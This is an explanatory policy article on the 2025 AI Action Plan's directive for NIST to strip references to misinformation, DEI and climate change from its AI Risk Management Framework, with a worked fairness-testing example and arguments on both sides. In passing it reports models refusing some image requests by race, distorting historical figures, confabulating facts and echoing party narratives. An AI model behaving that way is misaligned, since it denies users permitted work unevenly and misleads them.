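# The 2025 AI Action Plan's Directive to Revise the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

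## The directive and the framework it would change

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency in the US Department of Commerce, published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration asked NIST to change it. A single bullet point in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) directs NIST to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change." NIST began the revision but had not finished it by mid-2026, when NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still carried the notice "The AI RMF 1.0 is being revised."

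### Where the framework came from

The AI RMF originated in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which directed NIST to create a voluntary framework for organizations that build or use AI, as the House Science Committee noted in *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), its briefing paper for a hearing on the plan. The act became law in January 2021 as part of that year's defense authorization act. The framework's legal basis therefore predates the Biden administration's main executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, and the framework remained in place after President Trump repealed that order in January 2025.

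NIST drafted the framework in public over about eighteen months. *AI RMF Development* (2021), the agency's running log of the work, records a request for information on 29 July 2021, a summary of the replies, a first workshop that October and a concept paper on 13 December. NIST then released two drafts for written comment, discussing the first at a workshop in March 2022 and the second at another that October. It published the final text in January 2023. According to the introduction to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* in its online resource center, more than 240 organizations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed.

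This history matters more than it would for a regulation. NIST can't fine anyone for ignoring the AI RMF, and no one has to follow it unless another rule or a contract requires it. It has standing largely because many of the people expected to use it helped write it. The AI Action Plan does not specify whether NIST should go through the same steps to revise it.

NIST calls the framework "a living document" and promised from the start to update it as the technology, international standards and users' experience changed. NIST's resource center now puts that promise directly above a paragraph on the AI Action Plan's request for revisions. Unlike the updates NIST originally planned, which were to respond to technical change and user feedback, this request came from the White House with a list of subjects to remove.

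### What it contains

The framework covers machine-based systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of a set of objectives. NIST wrote it for any use of AI by organizations of any size in any sector, so it contains few instructions specific to, say, hospitals or banks. It treats AI as "socio-technical", meaning that risk depends on the people around a system and the setting they use it in as well as on the code. Accordingly, NIST lists possible harms to individuals, groups, organizations, society and the environment.

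Part 1 is about how to think about such risks and what would make a system worthy of trust. NIST names seven characteristics. A trustworthy system is:

- valid and reliable, so that it does the job it is for and keeps doing it
- safe
- secure and resilient, against attack and against unexpected conditions
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable, so that people can learn how it reached an output and what the output means
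- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

"Harmful bias" in the last item is NIST's term for systematic skew in data, computation or human judgment that can harm people or groups. That item is the characteristic closest to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), one of the directive's three subjects. DEI refers to policies on who takes part in an organization and how fairly it treats different groups.

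Part 2 is the Core, a list of outcomes that an organization should aim for. NIST sorts these under four functions and divides each function into categories and subcategories. Govern covers the organization's policies, lines of responsibility and habits. Map means working out what a system is for, who it will affect and what could go wrong. Measure means testing and tracking the risks identified by mapping, and Manage means deciding what to do about them. Govern applies at every stage of an organization's risk management, while the other three can apply to a particular system at a particular point in its life.

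A company that wants software to rank job applications, for example, would decide under Govern who answers for the tool and who can switch it off. Under Map, it would record which jobs the tool covers, where the training data came from and which applicants the tool might treat badly. Under Measure, it would test the rankings for accuracy and for differences between groups of applicants, among other things. If the tests found a problem, the company would decide under Manage whether to fix, restrict or drop the tool. The framework doesn't set a pass mark, so the company and any laws that apply to it determine how accurate the rankings must be and how large a difference between groups is too large.

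The Playbook, NIST's online companion to the Core, lists suggested actions for each outcome. NIST released a version alongside the AI RMF in January 2023 and the first complete version on 30 March 2023. Organizations can follow as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

NIST also encourages profiles, which adapt the framework to a particular purpose. NIST (2025) gives hiring as an example of a use-case profile. The best-known profile is NIST's own Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), published on 26 July 2024. It applies the AI RMF to systems that produce text, images and other content, and lists 12 risks that such systems create or make worse, with proposed actions for each. On 7 April 2026, while the revision of the framework was under way, NIST released a concept note for another profile, on critical infrastructure.

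At least three texts are involved: the AI RMF, the Playbook and the Generative AI Profile. The Playbook and the Profile take their structure from the AI RMF's Core, so if NIST deleted an outcome from the Core, the matching suggestions in both companions would no longer correspond to any outcome. Deleting words from the AI RMF's introductory prose would not change the companions, and NIST would have to edit them separately to remove the same words.

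### The AI Action Plan

On 23 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence," which called for an AI action plan within 180 days. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy led the drafting, and the administration received more than 10,000 public comments. Three officials signed the plan: Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser and director of that office; David Sacks, special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who signed as national security adviser.

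The plan has 23 pages of text. *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Katten, puts the number of federal policy actions in it at over 90. These are grouped under three pillars. The first, innovation, covers deregulation, open models, research and the government's own use of AI. The second, infrastructure, chiefly covers data centers, electricity and chip factories. The third, diplomacy and security, includes export controls and tests of advanced models for national security risks.

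The AI Action Plan mentions NIST repeatedly, mostly to give it more work. The White House wants NIST to help set standards for AI in fields such as healthcare and energy, publish guidelines for agencies that test AI systems, and help incident response teams prepare for AI failures. It also suggests that NIST consider turning its program for evaluating deepfake detectors into a formal guideline, because fabricated recordings could mislead courts. So although the administration wants the word "misinformation" removed from the AI RMF, it plainly regards some kinds of false AI-generated content as a problem for NIST to work on.

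The directive is in the second of the first pillar's 15 sections, "Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values." There, the White House says it wants developers to build AI with free expression in mind, government policy not to interfere with this, and the AI the government buys to reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas." The AI RMF revision is the first of the section's three recommended actions.

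The second action would have the government contract only with developers of frontier large language models (the most capable text-generating systems) who ensure that their models are objective and free from "top-down ideological bias." Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, commented on this phrase in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated edition of the plan. He read "top-down" as distinguishing deliberate steering from the political leanings that models often pick up from their training data without any developer choosing them. The president signed an executive order on the subject, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," the day the plan was released.

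The third action called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, to study whether advanced Chinese models repeat Chinese Communist Party talking points or censor their answers, and to publish the results "as appropriate." The Biden administration set up CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured and renamed it in June 2025. It has since changed names again. In an October 2026 press release, the NSA (2026) called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The AI RMF has kept its title. On 30 September 2026, NIST's topic page for its AI work, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed it as the AI Risk Management Framework.

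The directive appears alongside two other actions, both about what models tell their users, which suggests that the White House sees the AI RMF as affecting that too. The framework is mostly about how organizations manage AI of every kind, including systems that read X-rays or flag suspicious card payments and don't express opinions. Guidance on managing risk might influence how a developer trains a chatbot, so the administration's reasoning is understandable, but for most of the framework's possible uses the link to free speech is indirect.

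### What force the directive has

The White House labeled the directive a "recommended policy action", and the plan's introduction calls the whole plan a set of "policy recommendations." The plan isn't a statute, a regulation or an executive order. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, stressed in its summary that the plan's key proposals "are just that — proposals" and are limited to the tools of the federal government. Mondaq's legal summary, *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan*, similarly describes the plan as relying on powers that agencies already had, without new laws or regulatory mandates. On the day of the release, the president signed three executive orders to put parts of the plan into effect, covering data center permits, exports of American AI and the procurement of unbiased models. Judging by the summaries from CSET and the House Science Committee,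 none of them ordered a rewrite of the AI RMF.

For a company that uses the framework, then, the directive changed nothing on the day it appeared. Version 1.0 remained available and remained voluntary.

NIST, by contrast, belongs to an executive department whose secretary serves the president, and the White House office that led the plan also oversees how agencies carry it out. The directive puts the Department of Commerce in the lead, acting "through" NIST, so the department's leadership presumably also has a say in the new text. This makes the recommendation hard for NIST to turn down, whatever its legal status.

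Later descriptions of the directive reflect this double character. The House Science Committee wrote in a January 2026 briefing paper that the plan "encourages" NIST to revise the framework, while NIST wrote that the plan "tasked" it with doing so. NIST used stronger language still about the plan's recommendation on responding to AI incidents. It held a workshop on the subject in May 2026, and in the bulletin announcing the resulting report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), it attributed the work to a "federal directive" and linked to the AI Action Plan. That recommendation had no more formal authority than the one on the AI RMF. In practice, NIST seems to treat the plan's recommendations as assignments. Whether such an assignment could override what Congress asked for in the 2020 Act is a separate legal question.

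The assignment's requirements are much less clear than its source. The plan sets no deadline for the revision. The closest things to one are the introduction's general mention of goals for "near-term execution" and the reference in Katten's note to "the coming weeks and months" for the plan as a whole. The White House also does not define misinformation, DEI or climate change, or list the passages it wants removed.

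In footnote 6 to the directive, the White House cites only the AI RMF 1.0 (NIST AI 100-1), published in January 2023. The drafters could also have cited the Playbook and the Generative AI Profile, which were both public well before the plan. An archived copy of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), saved in January 2025, links to each of them. Read literally, the directive requires NIST to revise one document, and extending the deletions to the companions would be a further choice by NIST or its superiors. However, whoever wrote the bullet point may have used "AI Risk Management Framework" loosely, for the whole family of documents. CSET noticed within days that the AI RMF itself does not specifically mention misinformation, which gives that possibility some weight.

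The word "references" is also open to interpretation. On a narrow reading, NIST would delete only the named terms. On a broad reading, it would also remove related guidance on fairness, false content and environmental impact, even where none of the three terms appears. The capital letters in "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" fit the narrow reading somewhat better, since they suggest the name of a particular kind of program rather than any use of the word "equity". The section's heading and its remarks on social engineering favor the broad reading, since they suggest a concern with ideas as much as vocabulary. A narrow revision could take an editor a few hours, while a broad one might change the seven characteristics and the outcomes in the Core.

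## What the deletions would remove from the text

The AI RMF says little about the directive's three subjects. The words "misinformation" and "climate" don't occur in the running text of NIST's 42-page *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), and the phrase "diversity, equity, inclusion" occurs twice. The Generative AI Profile, which NIST published a year later under almost the same title, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), discusses misinformation but doesn't mention climate change by name.

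The counts below are for whole words, and they leave out text inside figures and the Profile's reference list.

| Term | AI RMF 1.0 | Generative AI Profile |
|---|---|---|
| misinformation | 0 | 6 (one hyphenated) |
| disinformation | 0 | 8 |
| "diversity, equity, inclusion" as a phrase | 2 | 0 |
| diversity | 7 | 3 |
| equity | 4 | 0 |
| inclusion | 2 | 1 |
| climate | 0 | 0 |
| planet | 8 | 2 |
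| carbon | 0 | 5 |

On the narrow reading, NIST would delete two phrases from the AI RMF. If it treated "diversity", "equity" and "inclusion" as separate references, it would have to edit nine passages, some of which have little to do with DEI. In one, NIST recommends "breadth and diversity of input" when organizations evaluate a system, which mostly means consulting more kinds of people.

### Misinformation

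The word search confirms CSET's observation that the AI RMF doesn't mention misinformation. It doesn't mention disinformation either. The closest topic it covers is accuracy, which NIST defines, following an international standard, as closeness to the true values. A model that misreads an X-ray is inaccurate in this sense, but few people would call its output misinformation. Even on the broad reading, it's hard to see what NIST could delete under this heading without abandoning the idea that AI systems should be accurate.

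The Profile, by contrast, lists "information integrity" as one of its 12 risks. NIST defines high-integrity information as information that people can trace to its source and verify, and that separates fact from opinion. It took this definition from a 2022 White House research roadmap. NIST also distinguishes misinformation, false or misleading content that someone produces or spreads unintentionally, from disinformation, which is intended to deceive or do harm. One of the Profile's examples is a synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which went viral and briefly pushed down the stock market.

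The Profile also has 212 suggested actions, each tagged with the risks it addresses. Only three contain the word "misinformation". One of them is to check a system's output for "harmful content, potential misinformation" and weapons-related material. On the narrow reading, NIST would edit those three actions and a few sentences describing the risk. The White House named misinformation but not disinformation, so a strictly literal edit would remove references to accidental falsehoods and keep references to deliberate ones, which seems unlikely to have been the intent.

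Under the broad reading, the deletions would remove much more, since 73 of the 212 actions, about a third, carry the "Information Integrity" tag. Most of these 73 are about provenance, meaning records of where a piece of content or training data came from and who has changed it. NIST suggests watermarks, digital signatures and tests of how often such methods fail. Many of the actions also carry tags for copyright, privacy or security, so NIST couldn't delete them as misinformation guidance without weakening its advice on those subjects. Removing them would also fit poorly with the AI Action Plan's support for detecting deepfakes.

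Confabulation, the Profile's term for false content that a model presents with confidence, would be a harder case. NIST treats it as a separate risk and warns that a made-up summary of a patient's records could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. But NIST also names confabulation as a source of misinformation. A very broad reading of the directive might therefore delete the guidance on confabulation along with the guidance on misinformation, although confabulation is a reliability problem that developers and their customers want to fix whatever their politics.

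So for misinformation, almost everything depends on whether "the framework" includes its companion documents. If it doesn't, the instruction has nothing to act on.

Some of NIST's wording supports including them. The Profile's title begins with the framework's name, and NIST calls it a "companion resource" for the AI RMF. In a note on version numbers at the front of the AI RMF, NIST also treats the framework "and its companion documents" as a single generation that shares a number. But the plan's footnote cites only the AI RMF, and NIST restated its task as revising "the NIST AI RMF (1.0)" on the web page that carries its *Executive Summary* (2023). NIST says in a notice on the Playbook's page that the Playbook will change after the AI RMF does, but the notice doesn't mention the Profile.

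It is also possible that the White House's drafters never searched the document they cited.

### Diversity, equity and inclusion

Of the three subjects, the AI RMF names only DEI, which it mentions twice. The more prominent mention is in GOVERN 3, one of the Core's 19 categories, which begins "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes are prioritized" and applies this to all of an organization's work on AI risk. The other is in an appendix, where NIST lists DEI experts among some 15 kinds of people who might help design an AI system.

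Both mentions of diversity, equity, and inclusion also include accessibility, which the White House did not name. If NIST deleted only the named terms, organizations following GOVERN 3 would prioritize "workforce accessibility processes", though NIST would more likely rewrite the sentence.

Other passages deal with related ideas, some about who does the work and others about how a system treats people. GOVERN 3.1 and MAP 1.2 are in the first group. Under GOVERN 3.1, a diverse team should inform decisions about risk, and NIST explains "diverse" as covering demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds. Under MAP 1.2, the people who work out a system's context should reflect "demographic diversity" as well as broad expertise. NIST says such teams share ideas and assumptions more openly and so notice more problems, though it cites no study for this. An editor could remove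 demographics from both outcomes and still leave a recommendation that engineers, lawyers and users work together.

Section 3.7, on fairness, is about how a system treats people. NIST writes there that fairness "includes concerns for equality and equity", which organizations serve by dealing with problems like harmful bias and discrimination. Deleting "and equity" would hardly change the meaning. The rest of the section doesn't use DEI vocabulary, and much of it is about statistics. NIST describes three kinds of bias:

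- systemic bias, which can be present in datasets, in an organization's practices and in society at large
- computational and statistical bias, which often comes from samples that don't represent the population
- human-cognitive bias, in how people interpret a system's output or fill in missing information

NIST adds that all three kinds of bias can arise without prejudice or intent to discriminate. The matching outcome in the Core, MEASURE 2.11, is a single line under which organizations should evaluate fairness and bias and document the results.

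A company can follow the guidance on team diversity without following the guidance on bias testing, or the reverse. For example, a team of five men with the same degree can test whether a model rejects women more often than men. If "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" in the directive means workforce programs, as the capital letters suggest, then the directive covers GOVERN 3 but not MEASURE 2.11. If it means any concern with unequal outcomes between groups, then MEASURE 2.11 and section 3.7 are the more important targets. Whether guidance on unequal outcomes is political at all is also disputed.

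GOVERN 3 also has an outcome with no obvious connection to DEI. Under GOVERN 3.2, organizations are meant to define who is responsible for overseeing AI systems and how people and AI divide the work. If NIST deleted all of GOVERN 3 because of its opening words, it would remove this outcome too. Under MAP 3.5, human oversight should follow the policies set under Govern, so MAP 3.5 would lose part of what it refers to. In the Profile, NIST reprints GOVERN 3.2 but not GOVERN 3 or 3.1, and attaches five actions to it, including independent evaluations and rules on which queries a chatbot should refuse. Those actions would no longer have a matching outcome. NIST could easily avoid all this by rewording the category or moving 3.2 elsewhere, but it could miss the problem in a quick edit.

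The broad reading would change the framework's structure as well as its wording. Without "fair, with harmful bias managed", a trustworthy system would have six characteristics instead of seven. An appendix lists the failure of earlier guidance to "adequately manage the problem of harmful bias" among the gaps that set AI apart from ordinary software, so the revised framework would have to drop that point or leave the gap open. NIST also ties six of the Profile's 12 risks to the fairness characteristic, including confabulation and intellectual property, which aren't mainly about fairness. Deleting a few phrases would presumably produce version 1.1, but dropping a characteristic looks more like a major revision, which is the only kind that changes the first digit under NIST's numbering scheme and would make it version 2.0.

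The Playbook would need its own edits. Its guidance on Govern, for example, includes a question about whether a model's outputs fit the organization's values "to foster public trust and equity". A search for "equity" would find this question, but a search for the full DEI phrase would not.

### Climate change

Neither the AI RMF nor the Profile contains the phrase "climate change". On the narrow reading, NIST would have nothing to delete.

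The AI RMF contains only a little language about the environment. It includes "the planet" among the things that AI might harm, mentions the energy demands of heavy computing, and lists sustainability as a core concept of responsible AI. One of its four uses of "sustainability" is about whether an organization itself will last. Under MAP 1.1, organizations consider a system's effects on people, society "and the planet". Of the 72 outcomes in the Core, only MEASURE 2.12 is chiefly about the environment. Under it, an organization assesses the environmental impact and sustainability of training and managing its models. None of these passages mentions carbon, emissions or warming, and a company might want much the same energy figures just to plan for its electricity bills.

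The Profile comes closer to the subject in its section on environmental impacts, where NIST cites an estimate that training one large language model can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights from San Francisco to New York. NIST also acknowledges that there was no agreed method for estimating such impacts. Four of the 212 actions carry the "Environmental" tag. In the one nearest to climate policy, NIST suggests that organizations check whether carbon capture or offset programs work, and guard against "green-washing". On the broad reading, NIST would probably remove that action, MEASURE 2.12 and the references to the planet. These deletions would remove much less text than those for information integrity.

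### A hypothetical résumé screener

Suppose a retailer wants to use a language model to read résumés and shortlist applicants for store-manager jobs. It decides to work through the Core before using the model on real applicants. The numbers below are invented.

| What the company does | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Finds out which employment laws apply (GOVERN 1.1) | Stays | Stays |
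| Picks a team with varied backgrounds and skills (GOVERN 3.1, MAP 1.2) | Stays, perhaps reworded | Loses at least the demographic part |
| Decides who can overrule the model (GOVERN 3.2) | Stays unless NIST deletes GOVERN 3 whole | Stays unless NIST deletes GOVERN 3 whole |
| Records the model's purpose and likely effects (MAP 1.1) | Stays | Stays, without "the planet" |
| Checks whether its data are representative (MAP 2.3) | Stays | Probably stays |
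| Tests whether the model picks good candidates (MEASURE 2.5) | Stays | Stays |
| Compares results for different groups (MEASURE 2.11) | Stays | Goes |
| Estimates the environmental impact (MEASURE 2.12) | Stays | Goes |
| Lets applicants report errors and appeal (MEASURE 3.3) | Stays | Stays |
| Decides whether to go ahead (MANAGE 1.1) | Stays | Stays |

Under the narrow reading, the deletions would change almost nothing for this company, provided that NIST keeps GOVERN 3.2. The important loss under the broad reading would be MEASURE 2.11.

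Say the company tries the model on 1,000 old résumés, half from men and half from women. Experienced managers have already judged 200 of the men and 200 of the women to be qualified. The model shortlists 190 men, of whom 160 are qualified, and 150 women, of whom 120 are qualified. It has judged 820 of the 1,000 résumés correctly, an accuracy of 82%. If the company tested only for overall accuracy, it might well be satisfied.

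NIST's Profile suggests several standard fairness metrics for MEASURE 2.11. Demographic parity compares the share of each group that the model shortlists, here 38% of the men and 30% of the women. Equal opportunity compares only the qualified applicants, and the model shortlists 80% of the qualified men but 60% of the qualified women. Equalized odds also requires equal error rates among the unqualified, and the model wrongly shortlists 10% of each group. The model's specific problem is therefore that it overlooks qualified women. The Playbook's only advice on which metric to use is that what to measure depends on the purpose, audience and needs of the evaluation.

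On the broad reading, a careful company could still find this gap. In its discussion of accuracy, NIST notes that measurements "may include disaggregation of results for different data segments", and splitting the results by sex would show 86% accuracy for men and 78% for women. But the word "may" makes this step optional, and the sentence gives a company no reason to choose sex or race as the segments. Employment discrimination law would still apply to the shortlist, and understanding that law would still be part of GOVERN 1.1. But the Core would no longer contain the line that turns this general legal duty into a test to run before launch.

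If the broad reading extended to the Profile, the company would also lose some advice on false content. A language model that summarizes résumés might credit an applicant with a degree they never earned. The company would lose NIST's suggestion to fact-check generated information, especially when it comes from multiple or unknown sources, because that suggestion is tagged only "Information Integrity." It might keep a separate suggestion to verify the sources and citations in a system's output, which is tagged only "Confabulation."

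## The arguments for and against the deletions

The AI Action Plan doesn't explain why NIST should delete references to these three subjects in particular. The closest it comes is a short passage, above the directive, about free speech and "social engineering agendas." Fuller reasons appear in executive orders that President Trump signed between January and July 2025, which make a fairly clear case about misinformation and DEI but none about climate change.

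### The administration's reasons

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump signed *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship* (2025). In it, he accused the Biden administration of pressing social media companies to suppress lawful speech under the guise of fighting "misinformation." He also forbade federal employees to use government resources in ways that would unconstitutionally abridge Americans' speech. The underlying worry is that if officials can label one side of a public debate as misinformation, they can promote their own account without passing a law.

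The same worry could apply to the Generative AI Profile, where NIST suggests checking a model's output for "potential misinformation." On a disputed question, a company might adopt the government's answer. But the order's main complaint is about coercion, and NIST can't coerce anyone.

Three days later, Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order that commissioned the AI Action Plan. It called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's 2023 AI order, then revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. That review could cover the Generative AI Profile, which NIST wrote under Biden's order, but not the older AI RMF. The Action Plan's directive filled this gap by applying to the AI RMF itself.

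Trump signed two orders against DEI in the same week. One ended DEI programs inside the federal government, and the other told agencies to encourage private employers to drop DEI preferences that the administration considers illegal. In GOVERN 3, a federal agency recommends that organizations prioritize workforce DEI, which fits badly with that policy.

The administration's most detailed statement about DEI in AI is *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the order Trump signed the day the plan came out. Its definition of DEI goes well beyond workforce programs to include distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how models represent people of different races or sexes, building in concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism," and discriminating on the basis of race or sex.

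Trump gave three examples without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when users asked for pictures. Government Executive's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025) connected this example to Google's image generator, which had also depicted Nazi soldiers as Black. Another model refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. The third model's response was that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

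The order sets two principles for the large language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires them not to manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI." Guidance to agencies from the White House budget office (OMB), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), restates the second principle without the words "such as DEI." The principles don't apply to NIST's own publications, but they show what the administration means by neutrality.

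The July order's definition would give NIST some support for the broad reading if NIST used it to interpret the directive. The definition includes "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias", which are close to two of the three kinds of bias in the AI RMF, systemic and human-cognitive. But it also includes discrimination, and an organization can hardly find discrimination in a model without the kind of test that MEASURE 2.11 calls for.

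None of these orders mentions climate change. In the plan's introduction, the White House promises to "reject radical climate dogma", but it is discussing the rapid construction of data centers and power plants. CSET noticed that the plan's energy proposals include geothermal power, nuclear fission and fusion, but not solar or wind. Someone who shares these priorities might object that NIST's advice to assess a model's environmental impact helps opponents of data centers make their case, but the administration hasn't made that argument about the AI RMF.

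EDUCAUSE Review's *Trump AI Action Plan*, a commentary for university technology staff, placed the directive within a government-wide effort to end policies on misinformation, DEI, and climate change. That effort probably explains why the directive includes climate change, but it isn't a reason to change guidance on AI risk.

### Changes at NIST in March 2025

NIST had already begun to remove some of this vocabulary. In March 2025, Wired reported that the agency had sent new instructions to scientists who work with the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. A few weeks later, Genevieve Smith, who directs a responsible AI program at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (2025) that NIST had dropped "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners and told them to prioritize "reducing ideological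 bias." The previous agreement had encouraged partners to look for bias and discrimination in what models produce.

In *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, Whitford also reported in April 2025 that the campaign against "ideological bias" had begun to reach government scientists and their partners. The AI Action Plan then applied a similar policy to the NIST framework, which anyone can use.

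The episode is some evidence for the broad reading of the directive, because NIST removed "AI fairness" even though it is the name of a technical field. But NIST also removed "AI safety", which the White House left out of the directive four months later, so the March list is an imperfect guide to the revision.

### The argument step by step

No official seems to have set out the whole argument for the deletions in one place. Put together from the orders, it runs roughly like this:

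1. What NIST recommends in the AI RMF affects what developers build.
2. Misinformation, DEI and climate change involve contested political judgments.
3. A technical agency's guidance should not contain such judgments.

The obvious objection to the claim about influence is that the AI RMF is voluntary. *Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes this point, arguing that the passages in question don't directly regulate how anyone builds a language model. Trump's examples don't establish the link either. He blamed the altered historical figures on training that put "DEI requirements" ahead of accuracy, but he didn't trace those requirements to NIST, and the AI RMF doesn't instruct developers to change the race of historical figures.

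Critics of the directive can't rely on this objection too heavily, because many of their warnings also depend on the framework being influential. Cody Venzke of the ACLU, a civil liberties group, said the changes "could preclude AI developers from considering discriminatory and unfair harms." That is too strong, since developers could still run the same tests after NIST deleted the advice to run them. The Leadership Conference (2025), a coalition of civil rights groups, said the plan recommends removing "any federal safeguards" against misinformation, discrimination or climate impacts, but discrimination law would remain in force.

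A smaller effect seems more likely. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who worked in the Biden White House, told Government Executive that the new policies could have a chilling effect on how agencies evaluate AI. An official choosing among several tests might well skip one the White House appears to dislike.

The claim that the subjects are political is harder to assess, because each of them mixes measurement with judgment. Smith argues that measuring bias is science, and some of her evidence supports this well. She and her colleagues gave ChatGPT text in ten varieties of English. Its responses to varieties other than Standard American and Standard British English showed 9% lower comprehension, 15% more condescension and 25% more demeaning content. Comprehension is an ordinary measure of quality. If a chatbot for public benefits misunderstands speakers of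 Indian English more often, it works less well, whatever one thinks of DEI. Condescension is harder to score, because someone has to decide what counts as condescending.

In Smith's other main example, she and another group of researchers asked image models for pictures of financial analysts. Only 16% of the results included women, although women are 43.9% of financial analysts in the United States. Whether a developer should match the real workforce, aim for half and half, or leave the model alone is a political judgment. A developer who adjusted the model to produce 43.9% women would make its pictures more accurate, but might also be accused of what the July order calls "manipulation of racial or sexual representation."

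Dean Ball, who later became the AI Action Plan's main drafter, had raised a related problem in *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a post on his blog Hyperdimensional. He wrote that if discrimination means any difference in outcomes between groups, almost any way of making decisions will discriminate. He argued that the sensible comparison is between the algorithm and the people who would otherwise decide. The résumé screener in the earlier example missed 40% of the qualified women. If the company's managers would have missed half of them when reading the same résumés, the screener is an improvement on this measure.

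This is a good objection to some definitions of discrimination. But a company that followed Ball's advice would have to do more testing by group than the AI RMF suggests, because it would need to test its managers too.

In its earlier guidance on AI bias, NIST wrote that "it is not possible to achieve zero risk of bias." Somebody therefore has to choose how much is acceptable, and the AI RMF leaves that choice to organizations and the law. The administration's argument is much stronger against GOVERN 3, where NIST recommends a disputed policy, than against MEASURE 2.11, where it asks only for an evaluation and a record of the results.

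One of Trump's examples supports keeping MEASURE 2.11. To show that a model refuses to celebrate white people's achievements but celebrates everyone else's, someone has to test for bias between groups by sending the model the same request with only the race changed and comparing its responses. If NIST deleted its advice on such tests, developers would have less encouragement to look for the fault Trump complained about.

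The term "misinformation" likewise covers both technical faults and disputed claims. In Politico's *How Trump's AI Orders Could Throw States for a Loop* (2025), Brenda Leong, a lawyer who directs the AI division at the firm ZwillGen, objected that the plan "shifts away from acknowledging" a well-documented technical problem, models' tendency to produce confident falsehoods. Inventing a court case is a technical fault, but NIST deals with that under confabulation. The administration is worried about disputed claims on public questions. A revision could address that worry and still keep the advice on invented facts.

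A developer can measure the electricity a training run consumed without taking any position on climate change. People disagree more about whether to count the resulting emissions as a harm, and how heavily to weigh them.

The last argument for the deletions is that technical guidance should avoid political judgments. Most critics would accept that as an ideal, but they object that choosing three subjects to remove is also a political judgment. Smith had said in April that calling fairness research ideological "is itself a political and ideological stance." After the plan came out, Tech Policy Press' *Trump's Order Against Woke AI Will Create Real Harm* accused the administration of redefining neutrality "through a political lens."

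Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) went further, calling the policy "top-down censorship" and comparing it to Chinese control of AI. Brookings treats the procurement rule as the way to enforce the NIST edits, but the plan lists them as separate actions, and a company can sell to the government without using the AI RMF. Rules about what a vendor's model may express could raise a serious First Amendment question. A government's edits to its own voluntary guidance do not raise the same question, even if the edits are bad.

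Supporters of the deletions can reasonably reply that if NIST stops recommending workforce DEI, it isn't telling companies to abandon it. Version 1.0 never used the words "climate change", and nobody seems to have taken that as a position on the climate. Supporters could add that including DEI in 2023 was also a political choice, so removing it is no less neutral.

Critics would answer that NIST reached its wording through public drafts and workshops. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), a digital rights group, stressed this in comments to the White House four months before the directive, calling the framework "consensus-driven." It also said the framework's account of trustworthy AI closely mirrors principles from Trump's first term. Still, a consensus among people who attend NIST's workshops can have a political slant.

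The reply about silence works better for a document that never mentioned a subject than for one that used to. Companies will know what NIST deleted and who asked for it, and some will take the deletion as a hint. The White House could have made the reply more convincing by giving NIST a general test, such as removing any advice that has no bearing on how well or safely an AI system works, and letting it apply the test to the whole text. MEASURE 2.11 would almost certainly pass that test. The opening of GOVERN 3 might fail, though NIST would defend it by arguing that diverse teams notice more problems.

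The July order also contains a milder remedy than deletion. It requires OMB to let vendors satisfy part of the neutrality principle by disclosing the instructions and specifications behind a model's ideological judgments. NIST could similarly mark which of its recommendations rest on value judgments.

An unnamed former official who had worked on AI in a federal agency told Government Executive that the administration was contradicting itself by wanting models to seek the truth while wanting NIST to stop mentioning misinformation. The official thought this implied removing material on the three subjects from training data, which would introduce new biases. But the directive covers NIST's text, not training data. The AI RMF would still call for accurate systems under the narrow reading, and probably under the broad one.

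### Testing Chinese models for party narratives

The plan's request that CAISI check Chinese models for Chinese Communist Party talking points is a useful test of the administration's neutrality. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, which also covered performance and security. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models.

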